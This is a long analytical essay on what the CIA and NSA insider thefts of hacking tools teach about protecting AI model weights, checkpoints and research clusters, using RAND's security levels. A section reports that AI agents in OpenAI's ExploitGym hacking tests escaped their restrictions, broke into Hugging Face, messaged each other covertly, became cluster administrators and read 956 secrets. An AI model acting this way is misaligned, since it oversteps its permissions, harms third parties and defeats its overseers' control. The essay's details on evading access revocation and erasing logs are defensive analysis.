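# What the thefts of CIA and NSA hacking tools teach about protecting AI research clusters and model checkpoints

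## Three thefts of hacking tools, and how an AI developer stores its models

Between the late 1990s and 2016, three people who worked for American intelligence agencies carried large amounts of secret material out of their workplaces. Joshua Schulte was a programmer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Harold Martin, a contractor, and Nghia Pho, an employee, worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computer networks. Much of the alarm about these cases concerned hacking tools, which are programs that let an agency into a phone, computer or network without the owner's knowledge, often through a flaw that the manufacturer has not yet found. All three men were insiders, meaning that their jobs gave them legitimate access to what they stole or mishandled.

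AI developers also hold files they badly want to keep secret. The most valuable are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer monitoring its use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organization RAND (2024), touches on the parallel, and later work on the subject has adopted its vocabulary. The report lists U.S. intelligence agencies first among its examples of organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and it cites press reports on the losses at the NSA and the CIA.

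But a passing remark is a weak argument. A spy agency's development network and an AI company's training machines hold different things and come under different laws, so each failure at the agencies needs to be compared separately with what AI companies do.

### The three cases

Schulte worked from 2012 to 2016 as a developer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which carries out the agency's hacking operations. He and his colleagues built their tools on DevLAN, a development network separate from the CIA's main office network. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*, managers moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a fellow developer. They had meant to take away his administrator privileges, which let him change a system's settings, permissions and logs. On April 20, after his colleagues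 had left the office, he used those privileges to copy the developers' entire archives from the network's backups. He sent the files from his home computer to WikiLeaks, an organization that publishes leaked documents, and wiped that computer's drives on May 5.

The CIA did not notice the theft for more than ten months. It learned of the loss on March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish the files under the name Vault 7. WikiLeaks had made 26 releases by November. Some concerned ways to break into Apple and Android phones and efforts to turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices (Neumeister, 2024, *Ex-CIA programmer gets 40 years for passing spy secrets to WikiLeaks*). An internal CIA task force counted 35 tools that WikiLeaks had described at length by October, with user guides and a limited amount of source code (*WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report*, 2017). The task force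 also admitted that if Schulte had given the files to a hostile state that kept quiet about them, the CIA might still not have known.

In March 2020, a jury convicted Schulte of contempt of court and lying to the FBI but deadlocked on the theft. A second jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking in July 2022. The judge later threw out an obstruction count but upheld most of the verdict, as Reuters reported in *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). On February 1, 2024, Judge Jesse Furman sentenced him to 40 years. Six years and eight months of that term are for images of child sexual abuse, a separate matter the FBI discovered when it searched his computers. The other 33 years and four months are for his other convictions.

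Martin's thefts went on for far longer. From December 1993 to August 2016, he worked for at least seven private companies that placed him as a contractor at several government agencies. He held clearances up to Top Secret and Sensitive Compartmented Information, a more restricted category. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* reports that he admitted in his plea agreement to taking classified material, on paper and in digital form, since the late 1990s. He kept it in his house and car. The documents covered NSA capabilities and targeting and foreign intrusion techniques, and some concerned the CIA's foreign sources, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. The Washington Examiner's *Ex-NSA contractor sentenced to nine years in prison for stealing secret documents* notes that Martin had also worked for the NSA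 unit that used the agency's hacking tools.

Investigators found Martin through the case of the Shadow Brokers, a group of unknown identity that began putting stolen NSA tools online in August 2016. Shortly before the first release, a Twitter account that investigators attributed to Martin sent cryptic messages. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, alerted the NSA to them, and the FBI obtained a warrant to search his property, according to Nextgov's *Ex-NSA Contractor to Serve 9 Years for Hoarding Classified Information* (2019). The same article reports that the theory linking him to the group faded because the government never publicly connected them and the group kept leaking while he was in jail. The U.S. attorney in Maryland, Robert Hur, told the Associated Press (2019) that there was no evidence Martin had ever passed classified information to anyone. Martin pleaded guilty to willful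 retention of national defense information, and in July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison.

Pho's job resembled Schulte's. He was a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit, from April 2006, and between 2010 and March 2015 he took Top Secret material to his Maryland home and kept it in several places there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*. CyberScoop described what he took as highly classified hacking tools. SecurityWeek reported that programs and data from his home eventually reached Russian hands, and that the leak led to the U.S. government's ban on Kaspersky software. Prosecutors asked for 96 months in prison, and in September 2018 the judge sentenced him to 66. Hur said the NSA had to "abandon important initiatives" to protect itself.

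The motives are less certain than the dates. Prosecutors said that Schulte wanted revenge on the CIA for its response to his earlier security breaches. Judge Furman broadly agreed, calling him "motivated by anger, spite and perceived grievance" toward people he believed had ignored his workplace complaints. Martin's defense said that he was a compulsive hoarder with a mental health disorder, the German broadcaster DW reported, but Hur thought that this explanation understated the seriousness of what he had done. Pho told the court that he had wanted to work from home and earn a promotion as he neared retirement, according to the Associated Press report *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018). Prosecutors did not accept this as a full explanation. In a sentencing memorandum quoted in *The Two Legitimacy Problems with the Nghia Pho Sentence*, on the national security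 blog emptywheel, they pointed out that he had taken material home for five years, longer than he would have needed to prepare for an annual performance review. Some of the material also had nothing to do with his work.

The Justice Department did not allege payment or a foreign handler in any of its three announcements. Knowing the motives also would not have helped anyone predict where the files would go. Pho gave the most innocent explanation of the three, yet his files reportedly ended up in Russia. Martin took material for the longest time, and no one has publicly shown that any of it went beyond his own property.

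### The parts of an AI research environment

A large language model turns text into numbers, passes the numbers through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A training run sets them. The training program starts with random weights, feeds the model a batch of text, measures the error *L* in its predictions, and calculates how *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version the rule is

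*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w*<sub>old</sub> − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *η* sets the size of the step. For a large model the program repeats this for weeks or months. RAND cited estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of them models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

No single machine could finish such a run in a reasonable time, so developers link thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), into a research cluster. With that many parts, something breaks often, and a crash without a saved copy would destroy the work done so far. The training program therefore saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each checkpoint contains a copy of the weights, often with the extra data needed to resume training, such as the position in the training text and the running averages that practical training rules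 keep for each weight. These files go to a checkpoint store, either a large file system that the whole cluster can reach or storage that the developer rents from a cloud company. One run produces many checkpoints, and researchers may want to keep earlier ones so they can return to them when training goes wrong or study when a certain ability first appeared.

People usually run programs on the cluster by submitting them to a job scheduler, software such as Slurm or Kubernetes that divides the machines among users. To fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on a narrower set of examples, a researcher writes a script that names the starting checkpoint, then asks the scheduler for, say, 64 GPUs for a day. The request waits in a queue until enough GPUs are free. The scheduler then starts the script under her account. The script loads the checkpoint's weights from the store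 into the GPUs' memory and writes a new checkpoint back when training ends.

On a conventionally configured cluster, the permissions of her account determine which checkpoints the script can open. She controls the script's code, so if it can load the weights for training, she can also make it save a copy elsewhere, unless another control prevents that. This setup isn't careless in itself, because fine-tuning requires a program to read the weights and research requires researchers to write new programs.

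Many more people need to use a model than need its files. Employees who test it for dangerous abilities or build products on it can usually do their work by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings require programs that load the weights, but hardly ever a copy that a person can carry off. The engineers who deploy a finished model have to get the files onto the machines that answer customers' requests. Administrators of the cluster and the store can typically read everything there, but their work seldom requires them to open a checkpoint.

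RAND based one of its main recommendations on this difference between using the weights and reading them. Its researchers argued that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full set, so a developer can place an interface between users and the weights that resists copying. They thought the model's architecture, the design of the network before training sets the weights, was much harder to protect because many people need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

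The security and AI specialists whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to limit the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company drastically cuts that number, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Practice has sometimes been looser than either group would like. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops, though she expected companies to increasingly confine weights to data centers.

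### RAND's five security levels

RAND considered five settings in which a developer must protect weights: the training run, the research environment (mainly work on existing large models, such as fine-tuning), internal use of the models, the public service customers use over the internet, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. The first two most resemble the place where Schulte worked. RAND proposed a common scale of protection for all five settings, from SL1 to SL5, that ranks a system by the attackers it can withstand.

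| Level | What the system can withstand | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals, with moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing a low-priority target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
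| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations to which the strongest states give priority |

RAND says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely" thwart the attackers in question, but only that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

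To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. With the experts' help, they scored the feasibility of each method from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. They generally assigned a measure against a method to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on that method. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 should also have every measure from SL1 and SL2.

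SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels meant to stop insiders. SL2 doesn't have to stop them, although RAND noted that they are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level." A company could meet every requirement of SL2, including keeping weights only on servers, using strong passwords and hiring outside reviewers, and still be open to theft by its own staff. At SL3, the company gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them use an interface that resists copying. It also runs a program to detect insider threats and has at least two independent layers of security. RAND grouped insiders with outside criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment, but conceded that the measures only partly overlap. A company that has spent an SL3 budget may therefore be much better protected against one than the other.

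Schulte fits SL3 almost exactly, as a disgruntled employee with technical skill and inside knowledge. Martin and Pho fit less well. On the public evidence, neither meant to give the material to anyone, and the danger came from copies kept outside the agencies' defenses. RAND treated "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" as a separate method of attack. Whoever finds such a copy can ignore the main system, and may be far more capable than the person who made it. An employee recruited or placed by a foreign intelligence service is a different problem, because he has a state's resources behind him. The higher levels partly address this. SL4 includes occasional integrity tests of employees, and SL5 calls for rules so strict that even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

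AI companies do not publish where they stand on this scale. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that aims to make SL5 possible, guessed in May 2025 that most leading developers were "just finishing SL2" and on the way to SL3, with a few perhaps adopting parts of SL4 and some much further behind. If the guess was right, the typical leading developer was then just reaching the point on the scale where protection against its own employees begins. Companies may have moved since.

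The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) develops the scale's top level into a security standard for AI data centers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, proposes five parallel levels for research methods, which are the training techniques, code and know-how behind a model. These methods are harder to isolate than weights because they are spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal one. The report's main remedy is compartmentation, which means splitting information so that each person can access only the part their work needs.

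RAND's levels help determine how much protection is needed against a given attacker. Whether an AI developer is vulnerable to the particular thefts that the CIA and the NSA suffered depends on which conditions of those thefts also hold around its research cluster and checkpoint store. Schulte had administered systems that he also used as a developer, and he could reach the backups. Martin and Pho took material out of secure buildings for years and kept it at home. All three had passed the government's vetting, and all three went to prison under laws that protect national defense information. Where similar conditions hold at an AI developer, whether the same kind of theft would succeed also depends on whether model weights are small enough to carry off and useful enough to a thief.

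## When a lesson from one kind of theft applies to another

A lesson drawn from a theft is a claim that a condition was present, that it made the theft possible in an explainable way, and that a particular harm followed. "The CIA should have guarded its tools better" is not yet a lesson in this sense, because it includes neither a condition the agency could have changed nor the route to the tools that the change would have closed.

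A lesson from the CIA and NSA thefts applies fully to an AI developer if the developer has the same condition that contributed to the theft, the condition would open the same route to a thief, and the loss would do the same kind of damage. If the condition opens a different route or leads to a different harm, the lesson applies in altered form, and the remedy usually has to change too. The lesson does not apply if the developer lacks the condition or a thief would gain nothing from it.

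A lesson from one theft is useful elsewhere if it is specific enough to point to a measure that would have blocked the theft, and general enough to describe a weakness another organization could have. "Valuable files attract thieves" is true of the CIA, an AI company and a film studio, but none of them could act on it. A sentence about one server on DevLAN is too narrow because it applies only to DevLAN.

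### Removable drives as a worked example

The CIA's task force found that DevLAN had "no effective removable media controls." Removable media are portable storage devices, such as USB sticks and external hard drives. An organization can control them by disabling ports, accepting only registered drives or logging every file copied to one.

DevLAN was isolated, so a person who wanted its files at home could not simply email them and would most likely have carried them out on a drive. The readable parts of the task force's report do not state how the files left the building, so this is an inference, though a strong one. The harm came when WikiLeaks published documents that exposed, to varying degrees, how the CIA conducts its hacking operations.

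Whether the lesson about USB ports applies to an AI developer depends on where the model weights are kept. If the weights never leave the data center and researchers reach the cluster over the network from their laptops, blocking the laptops' USB ports would do little to protect the checkpoints, because the laptops hold no weights to copy. A thief would send the checkpoint out over the network instead. The lesson therefore has to be broadened to controlling every channel that can carry files that large, and the main concern here is network egress, meaning data that leaves the network.

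If researchers keep weights on their own laptops, as Thiergart said some still did in 2025, an open port matters as much as it did on DevLAN. The harm would still be different, because a thief can run stolen weights, while much of what WikiLeaks published was documentation.

The closest match is with research methods, which RAND noted are harder than weights to keep in one place. Some of the published CIA files came from Confluence, where the developers shared documents. An AI company's internal research notes are similar material, and a competitor who has read them can't be made to forget them. The lesson applies fully to notes on a laptop with an open port.

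Even at the CIA, it is hard to say how much the missing controls mattered. The task force also found that users shared administrator passwords, that most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The theft may have depended on only some of these weaknesses.

DevLAN also held the "Gold folder," which contained the final versions of all the tools. The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have it, because the folder was better protected, its size made it harder to export, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though Gold held newer ones that were easier to exploit. Apparently one collection on the network was stolen and another was not, which is the closest thing to an experiment in the public record. But the Gold folder differed from the stolen files in both protection and size,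 so the comparison can't show which difference kept it from being stolen.

### What three exposed cases can show

The thefts by Schulte, Martin and Pho are public because they were discovered, Schulte's through WikiLeaks and Martin's through a tip from Kaspersky. An insider who secretly copied the same material for a foreign intelligence service might not appear in any court record. The CIA's task force admitted that the agency might not have detected such a theft from DevLAN, and that the same was true for "the vast majority of data" on its mission systems, the computer systems that operational units ran for themselves. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent patient spies relative to angry or careless insiders.

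Because of this bias, the three exposed cases cannot show how often insiders steal or what the typical thief wants. One theft is still enough to show that a route works, and a poorly guarded backup is as useful to a spy as to a programmer with a grievance. But undiscovered thieves may have used other routes, so a developer that closed every route in these cases could still lose its model weights through one that nobody has described.

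There is also no proper comparison group. The task force said other CIA mission systems shared DevLAN's weaknesses, but no comparable theft from them is publicly known, and the agency called the DevLAN theft the largest data loss in its history. It is unclear from the record whether the weaknesses seldom led to theft or the CIA seldom noticed when they did.

The task force's report also has large gaps. The public version contains nine of at least 49 pages, with long passages blacked out. The task force put the loss at anywhere from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes and called its account of the scope and timing "educated assumptions." It wrote the report in October 2017, well before either of Schulte's trials.

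Schulte's trials filled in some of the story, but it took a second jury to convict him of the theft. The findings about weak controls on the DevLAN network hold no matter who took the files, because WikiLeaks could not have published them unless they had left the network. Any lesson drawn from Schulte's quarrel with his managers, or from the privileges he kept after it, depends on the second jury having been right.

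No one has proved that Martin had any part in the Shadow Brokers leak, so his case supports the claim that keeping copies at home creates a risk, but not the claim that those copies led to the NSA's tools appearing online. Pho's case comes closer to showing harm, though the claim that his files reached Russia comes from press reports.

### The public record on stolen weights

AI developers have hardly any record of model theft to learn from, biased or not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It listed other breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems.

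The finding may have been wrong even then, depending on what counts as theft. In 2023, Meta was giving its LLaMA model to people who applied through an online form. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* reports that a user of the message board 4chan then posted two versions of the weights as a torrent, a file-sharing link that anyone could use. People usually call this a leak because Meta was already giving the files to outsiders. But the result for Meta was much the same as a theft, because it lost control over who could run the model.

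That finding is now too strong as stated because of one later event. Fireworks AI, which runs and customizes models for more than 10,000 business customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. The intruders first used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts, and later reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. On November 9 Fireworks confirmed that the break-ins had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights.

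Fireworks has confirmed that intruders reached weights belonging to its customers. This falls short of the theft of a leading developer's model because Fireworks hosts other companies' work, the models were unfinished, and the company's quoted wording does not establish that anyone copied them in usable form. The attackers were also outsiders. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, identifies them as a financially motivated criminal group and places the breaches in a wave of attacks aimed mainly at hijacking access to models and reselling it.

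No confirmed theft of weights from a leading developer appears to have become public since December 2025, though other kinds of incidents have. Outsiders reportedly used Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted, by guessing its location (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). When the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of bugging a conference room, the company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights (Forlini 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). Thieves have, however, taken research property from at least two leading companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues that many similar cases have probably stayed secret.

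### How much the silence proves

For a theft to enter the public record, the victim usually has to notice it, and then someone has to disclose it. The CIA did not notice the theft of its tools. OpenAI did notice when a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology, though the hacker did not reach the systems that held the code for its GPT models. The company told its staff in April 2023, but the public learned of the break-in only in July 2024, from the New York Times, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI had not told the FBI either, on the grounds that no customer or partner data had been stolen, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*.

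Other companies may not hear of such incidents even privately. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that an attack discovered by one organization often remains unknown to others until it happens again. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, coordinates some of the leading companies, but AI has no dedicated body like those in finance and energy for sharing information about security incidents.

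A short calculation shows what follows. Let *p* be the chance that a company notices a theft of weights, and *q* the chance that a theft it has noticed becomes public. The chance that any one theft becomes public is then *d* = *pq*. If companies notice half of all thefts and two in five of those come out, *d* is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they serve only as an illustration. Each theft stays hidden with probability 1 − *d*, so if there have been *n* thefts and they come to light independently of one another,

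P(none becomes public) = (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each successful theft independently has a probability *d* = 0.2 of becoming public, the chance that none of three becomes public is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

| Chance that a theft becomes public (*d*) | Silence after 1 theft | After 3 thefts | After 10 thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
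| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.008 | nearly 0 |

Silence is still some evidence against theft. If *d* = 0.2, someone who began by thinking "no thefts" and "three thefts" equally likely should move to about 66% for "no thefts," since 1 / (1 + 0.51) ≈ 0.66. But the chance of silence would fall below one in twenty only if there had been at least 14 thefts.

Different kinds of thief also need different values of *d*. A thief who posts the weights online reveals the theft, so *d* is close to 1. The absence of any such posting is therefore good evidence that nobody has stolen and leaked a leading AI company's weights, as Schulte did with the CIA's hacking tools. A state that wants a model for its own use has good reason to hide the theft, so *d* may be close to 0. The lack of known cases is almost no evidence that this kind of theft hasn't happened, and it is even weaker evidence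 about recent months, because news of a breach can take a year or more to come out.

The other reading is that few people have tried to steal weights, or that most who tried failed. This would also explain the lack of reported thefts, because if *n* is zero there are none to report, whatever the value of *d*. There are also reasons to expect few attempts. A competitor can query a model at scale and train its own on the answers without breaking in. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities through large networks of accounts, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Criminals who want quick money can resell stolen access to a model, which buyers can use without owning the hardware to run it.

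*Frontier AI Auditing*, however, gives what is known about the companies' security and the difficulty of stopping sophisticated attackers as reasons to suspect many hidden cases. This infers theft from weak security, and the CIA's other mission systems show how uncertain that inference is. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which of the two readings is right.

The disagreement matters a good deal when a company decides how much to spend on security, but less when it judges whether a particular weakness would let a thief succeed, because it can hire testers to attempt the theft. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better specifications for such tests second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

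## Systems run by the people who use them

Some of the programmers who wrote the CIA's hacking tools also ran the servers they worked on. One was Schulte, who, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, temporarily administered one server and the programs the group used to build its tools.

That server ran ESXi, software that lets one physical machine act as many separate computers, called virtual machines. One of them hosted Confluence, the developers' wiki. Anyone who controlled ESXi could start, stop, save and restore every virtual machine on the server. The server's root account, which had full control over it, therefore mattered more than administrator privileges in any single program.

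The developers kept the root password on a page of that same wiki. emptywheel's *What Is the Root User?* (2020) quotes trial testimony from a former colleague of Schulte. The colleague, who testified under the name Jeremy Weber, said that only members of his group, the Operational Support Branch, could open the page, and that many of the group's test machines had passwords only because the software required one. In January 2015 a user who had seen the passwords page wondered whether the security staff would have a heart attack over it. A colleague replied that access was limited to the branch, adding "idk if that helps." Two months later Schulte emailed the branch to say he had put the server's passwords on a separate page, also restricted to the branch.

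At the trial, Weber denied that Schulte ever complained that DevLAN was vulnerable to theft. If Schulte had raised such a problem with the development programs, Weber said, "I would have told him to fix it." Prosecutors wanted the answer because it hurt Schulte's defense, but it also fairly describes who was responsible for security on that server.

Nobody outside the group closely monitored DevLAN. The CIA's task force found that it had no user activity monitoring (recording and reviewing what each person does on a system) and no robust audit of its servers. The task force thought these measures could have deterred or detected the theft, and possibly prevented it. The agency frequently reviewed "privileged users," the people with elevated powers over a system, but those reviews covered the main office network and left out developers like Schulte.

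### How Schulte kept his access

When managers moved Schulte to another branch in March 2016, he lost his rights over a project he had worked on. In April he used his administrator privileges to restore them. His superiors found out, warned him, and ordered that administrator privileges move immediately from the developers to another division. Up to this point the CIA had handled the matter well, catching the abuse within weeks and taking the privileges away from all the developers.

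But the transfer was incomplete. Patrick Leedom, a forensic expert testifying for the government, described it in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, 2020), the transcript of the first trial. On April 15 Schulte logged in to the server with an SSH key, which replaces a password with two matching files, one stored on the server and one kept by the user. The next day the new administrators changed the passwords, with mixed results.

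| Schulte's way in | What the administrators did on April 16 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The server's root password | Changed it | The old password stopped working |
| His SSH key on the server | Left it in place | He could still log in |
| The session he had opened on April 15 | Left it open | He could still give commands |
| Confluence's administrator password and keys | Replaced them | He lost access until he restored an older state of the virtual machine |

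A server checks a password when someone logs in, so a new password has no effect on a session that is already open. Leedom found no record that the April 15 session ever closed.

On the evening of April 18, Schulte opened the server's command history in a text editor. This file labeled every command with its session number, and Leedom called it one of the few places where an investigator could see what a particular user had done. The commands from Schulte's session are missing from the version that remained on the server. Two days later, he restored the Confluence machine to its state before the password change, copied a backup, and deleted hundreds of log files.

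Leedom recovered some of the missing commands. Parts of the old file had survived in leftover disk space on the server, and Schulte's workstation had kept fragments of text that had appeared on his screen. This evidence helped convict him, but the CIA did not have it in 2016. In *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, 2022), the transcript of the second trial, Leedom said he joined the investigation a few weeks after WikiLeaks began publishing, nearly a year after the theft.

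### The shared password in court

Shared passwords also let Schulte's lawyers argue that root activity did not identify him, since many people could act as root. Sophos' *Trial for accused CIA leaker ends in hung jury* reports that the defense emphasized the network's weak passwords, one of which was "mysweetsummer." Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist working for the defense, applied the argument to Schulte's colleague, called Michael in the court papers. Prosecutors had said that Michael could not have copied the backups because he had never had administrator privileges in the development programs. Bellovin replied that this was untrue, because a shared password would have let him in. emptywheel's *Steve Bellovin Weighs in on the Schulte Mistrial Request* (2020) dismissed the point as frivolous, and the blog had already noted that Schulte himself put the root password on the page.

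Nobody can know how much this argument contributed to the first jury's deadlock. The prosecution's best answer relied on a credential that Schulte did not share, his private key. Leedom tied the April 15 session to Schulte through his workstation's network address and the key's "fingerprint," an identifier that matched the key file on his machine. If Schulte had logged in with only the shared password, prosecutors would have had to rely much more on the network address.

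An AI developer has the same practical reason to give each person a separate credential. Even if a shared password never helps a thief get in, it weakens the evidence after a theft and makes everyone who knew it a suspect.

### A certified network

DevLAN had gone through the CIA's formal certification and accreditation, and the task force accepted that it met every agency requirement at the time of the breach. Leedom found the extensive paperwork that accreditation requires, including security policies and network maps. DevLAN's isolation protected it well from outsiders, but not from Schulte, who worked on the network.

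A system like DevLAN could meet the agency's requirements without monitoring user activity. The units that owned these systems could decide whether and how to police themselves. The task force also found that no single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure and stayed that way. It attributed this arrangement to the units' need for speed and special functions.

An AI developer could end up in the same position without breaking any rule, since RAND's SL2 doesn't require a company to stop insiders. A security certificate for the company's offices or public service may not cover the research cluster. An outsider trying to judge whether the weights are safe from insiders would want to know which systems the assessors examined and whether the standard required anyone to monitor administrators.

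### An accident inside OpenAI

The most detailed public account of a leading developer's research systems exists because of an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, running commands and pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing each one. They were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with each other.

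OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the exercises. They then gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. On July 19 they read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials that programs use to prove their identity) from a cloud service where OpenAI stored them. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data, and its account describes no theft of model weights.

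The company had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and using the internet when it should not have been able to. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop them.

On July 5, after an outage, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI shut the service down, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. The hacking tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 incident had not understood the importance of the agents' messages to one another.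 The company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Leedom's testimony to the jury about DevLAN helps explain the June 27 decision. Investigators first establish what is normal on a network so they can recognize what isn't. He said that normal activity on a network where people build hacking tools differs from normal activity at a business that works in spreadsheets. OpenAI's responders saw what looked like hacking on a system that was running hacking tests, so they had a ready explanation, which was correct but incomplete.

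Both organizations also caught an early abuse and then dealt with only part of it. The CIA changed Schulte's password but left his key and open session in place, and OpenAI closed the routes it had found while agents found others. The cases are only partly alike, because the CIA could have removed the key from its server, while some of the flaws the agents used were unknown even to the software's maker.

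Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. In a letter to the company, Representative Greg Casar pointed out that the independent investigators could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13 (Casar, 2026). The 956 secrets were read outside that period. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped it validate its key findings.

### Accounts, credentials and cluster software

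"Root" can mean several things on a research cluster. A researcher often has root inside a container, an isolated environment where her program runs, so that she can install the software she needs. If the container works as intended, she can't control anything outside it. Root on the physical machine is much more powerful because it gives access to every container on that machine. A cluster administrator controls all the machines, and an administrator of the cloud account may control the checkpoint store as well. Schulte's access to the ESXi server resembled root on the physical machine.

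Leading developers do not publish how many of their researchers hold these higher privileges. A company that gives them only to a separate infrastructure team avoids one of DevLAN's main weaknesses, provided researchers cannot break out of their containers. OpenAI's agents escaped from a container on July 19 and became cluster administrators. A human insider with the same skill might have been able to do this too.

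Shared accounts are common because thousands of programs may need the same package service or dataset, and one account is easier to manage than thousands. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the package service by design. The agents first used it to post messages, which required no break-in, and later as a starting point for gaining administrator privileges. OpenAI removed the credential from new research workloads after the July 5 alert. A shared service account also has the flaw that Schulte's lawyers exploited, because a log that contains only the account's name cannot show which program made a request or whose program it was.

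Credentials also end up in places where nobody meant to store them. A researcher who wants a script to load a private dataset can paste the access key into the code, or into a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. This works immediately, but every later copy of the file contains the key. In 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reported that AI clusters that criminals had broken into held database passwords, private SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack accounts. Many machines had also kept a history of past commands, some of which could contain secrets. These credentials were less protected than DevLAN's password page, which only one branch could read.

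The criminals had entered through Ray, a widely used open-source program that spreads AI work across many machines. Part of Ray accepts jobs over the network and runs them. It did not check who submitted them, so anyone who could reach it could run any code on the cluster. Security researchers reported this as a critical flaw in 2023. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that it was a flaw. Ray is meant to run code, and Anyscale instructs users in the documentation to provide the security themselves by keeping the cluster on a safe network.

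Many users did not do so. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters in the first wave of attacks, which began by September 2023, and many of them ran with root privileges. Most of the intruders used the expensive chips to mine cryptocurrency. A second wave followed in 2025. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first study. Some of these were decoys that security researchers had set up, and they confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or already compromised. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered token authentication, which requires a job to come with a valid credential, but users have to turn it on. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of software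 flaws, still listed the flaw as disputed.

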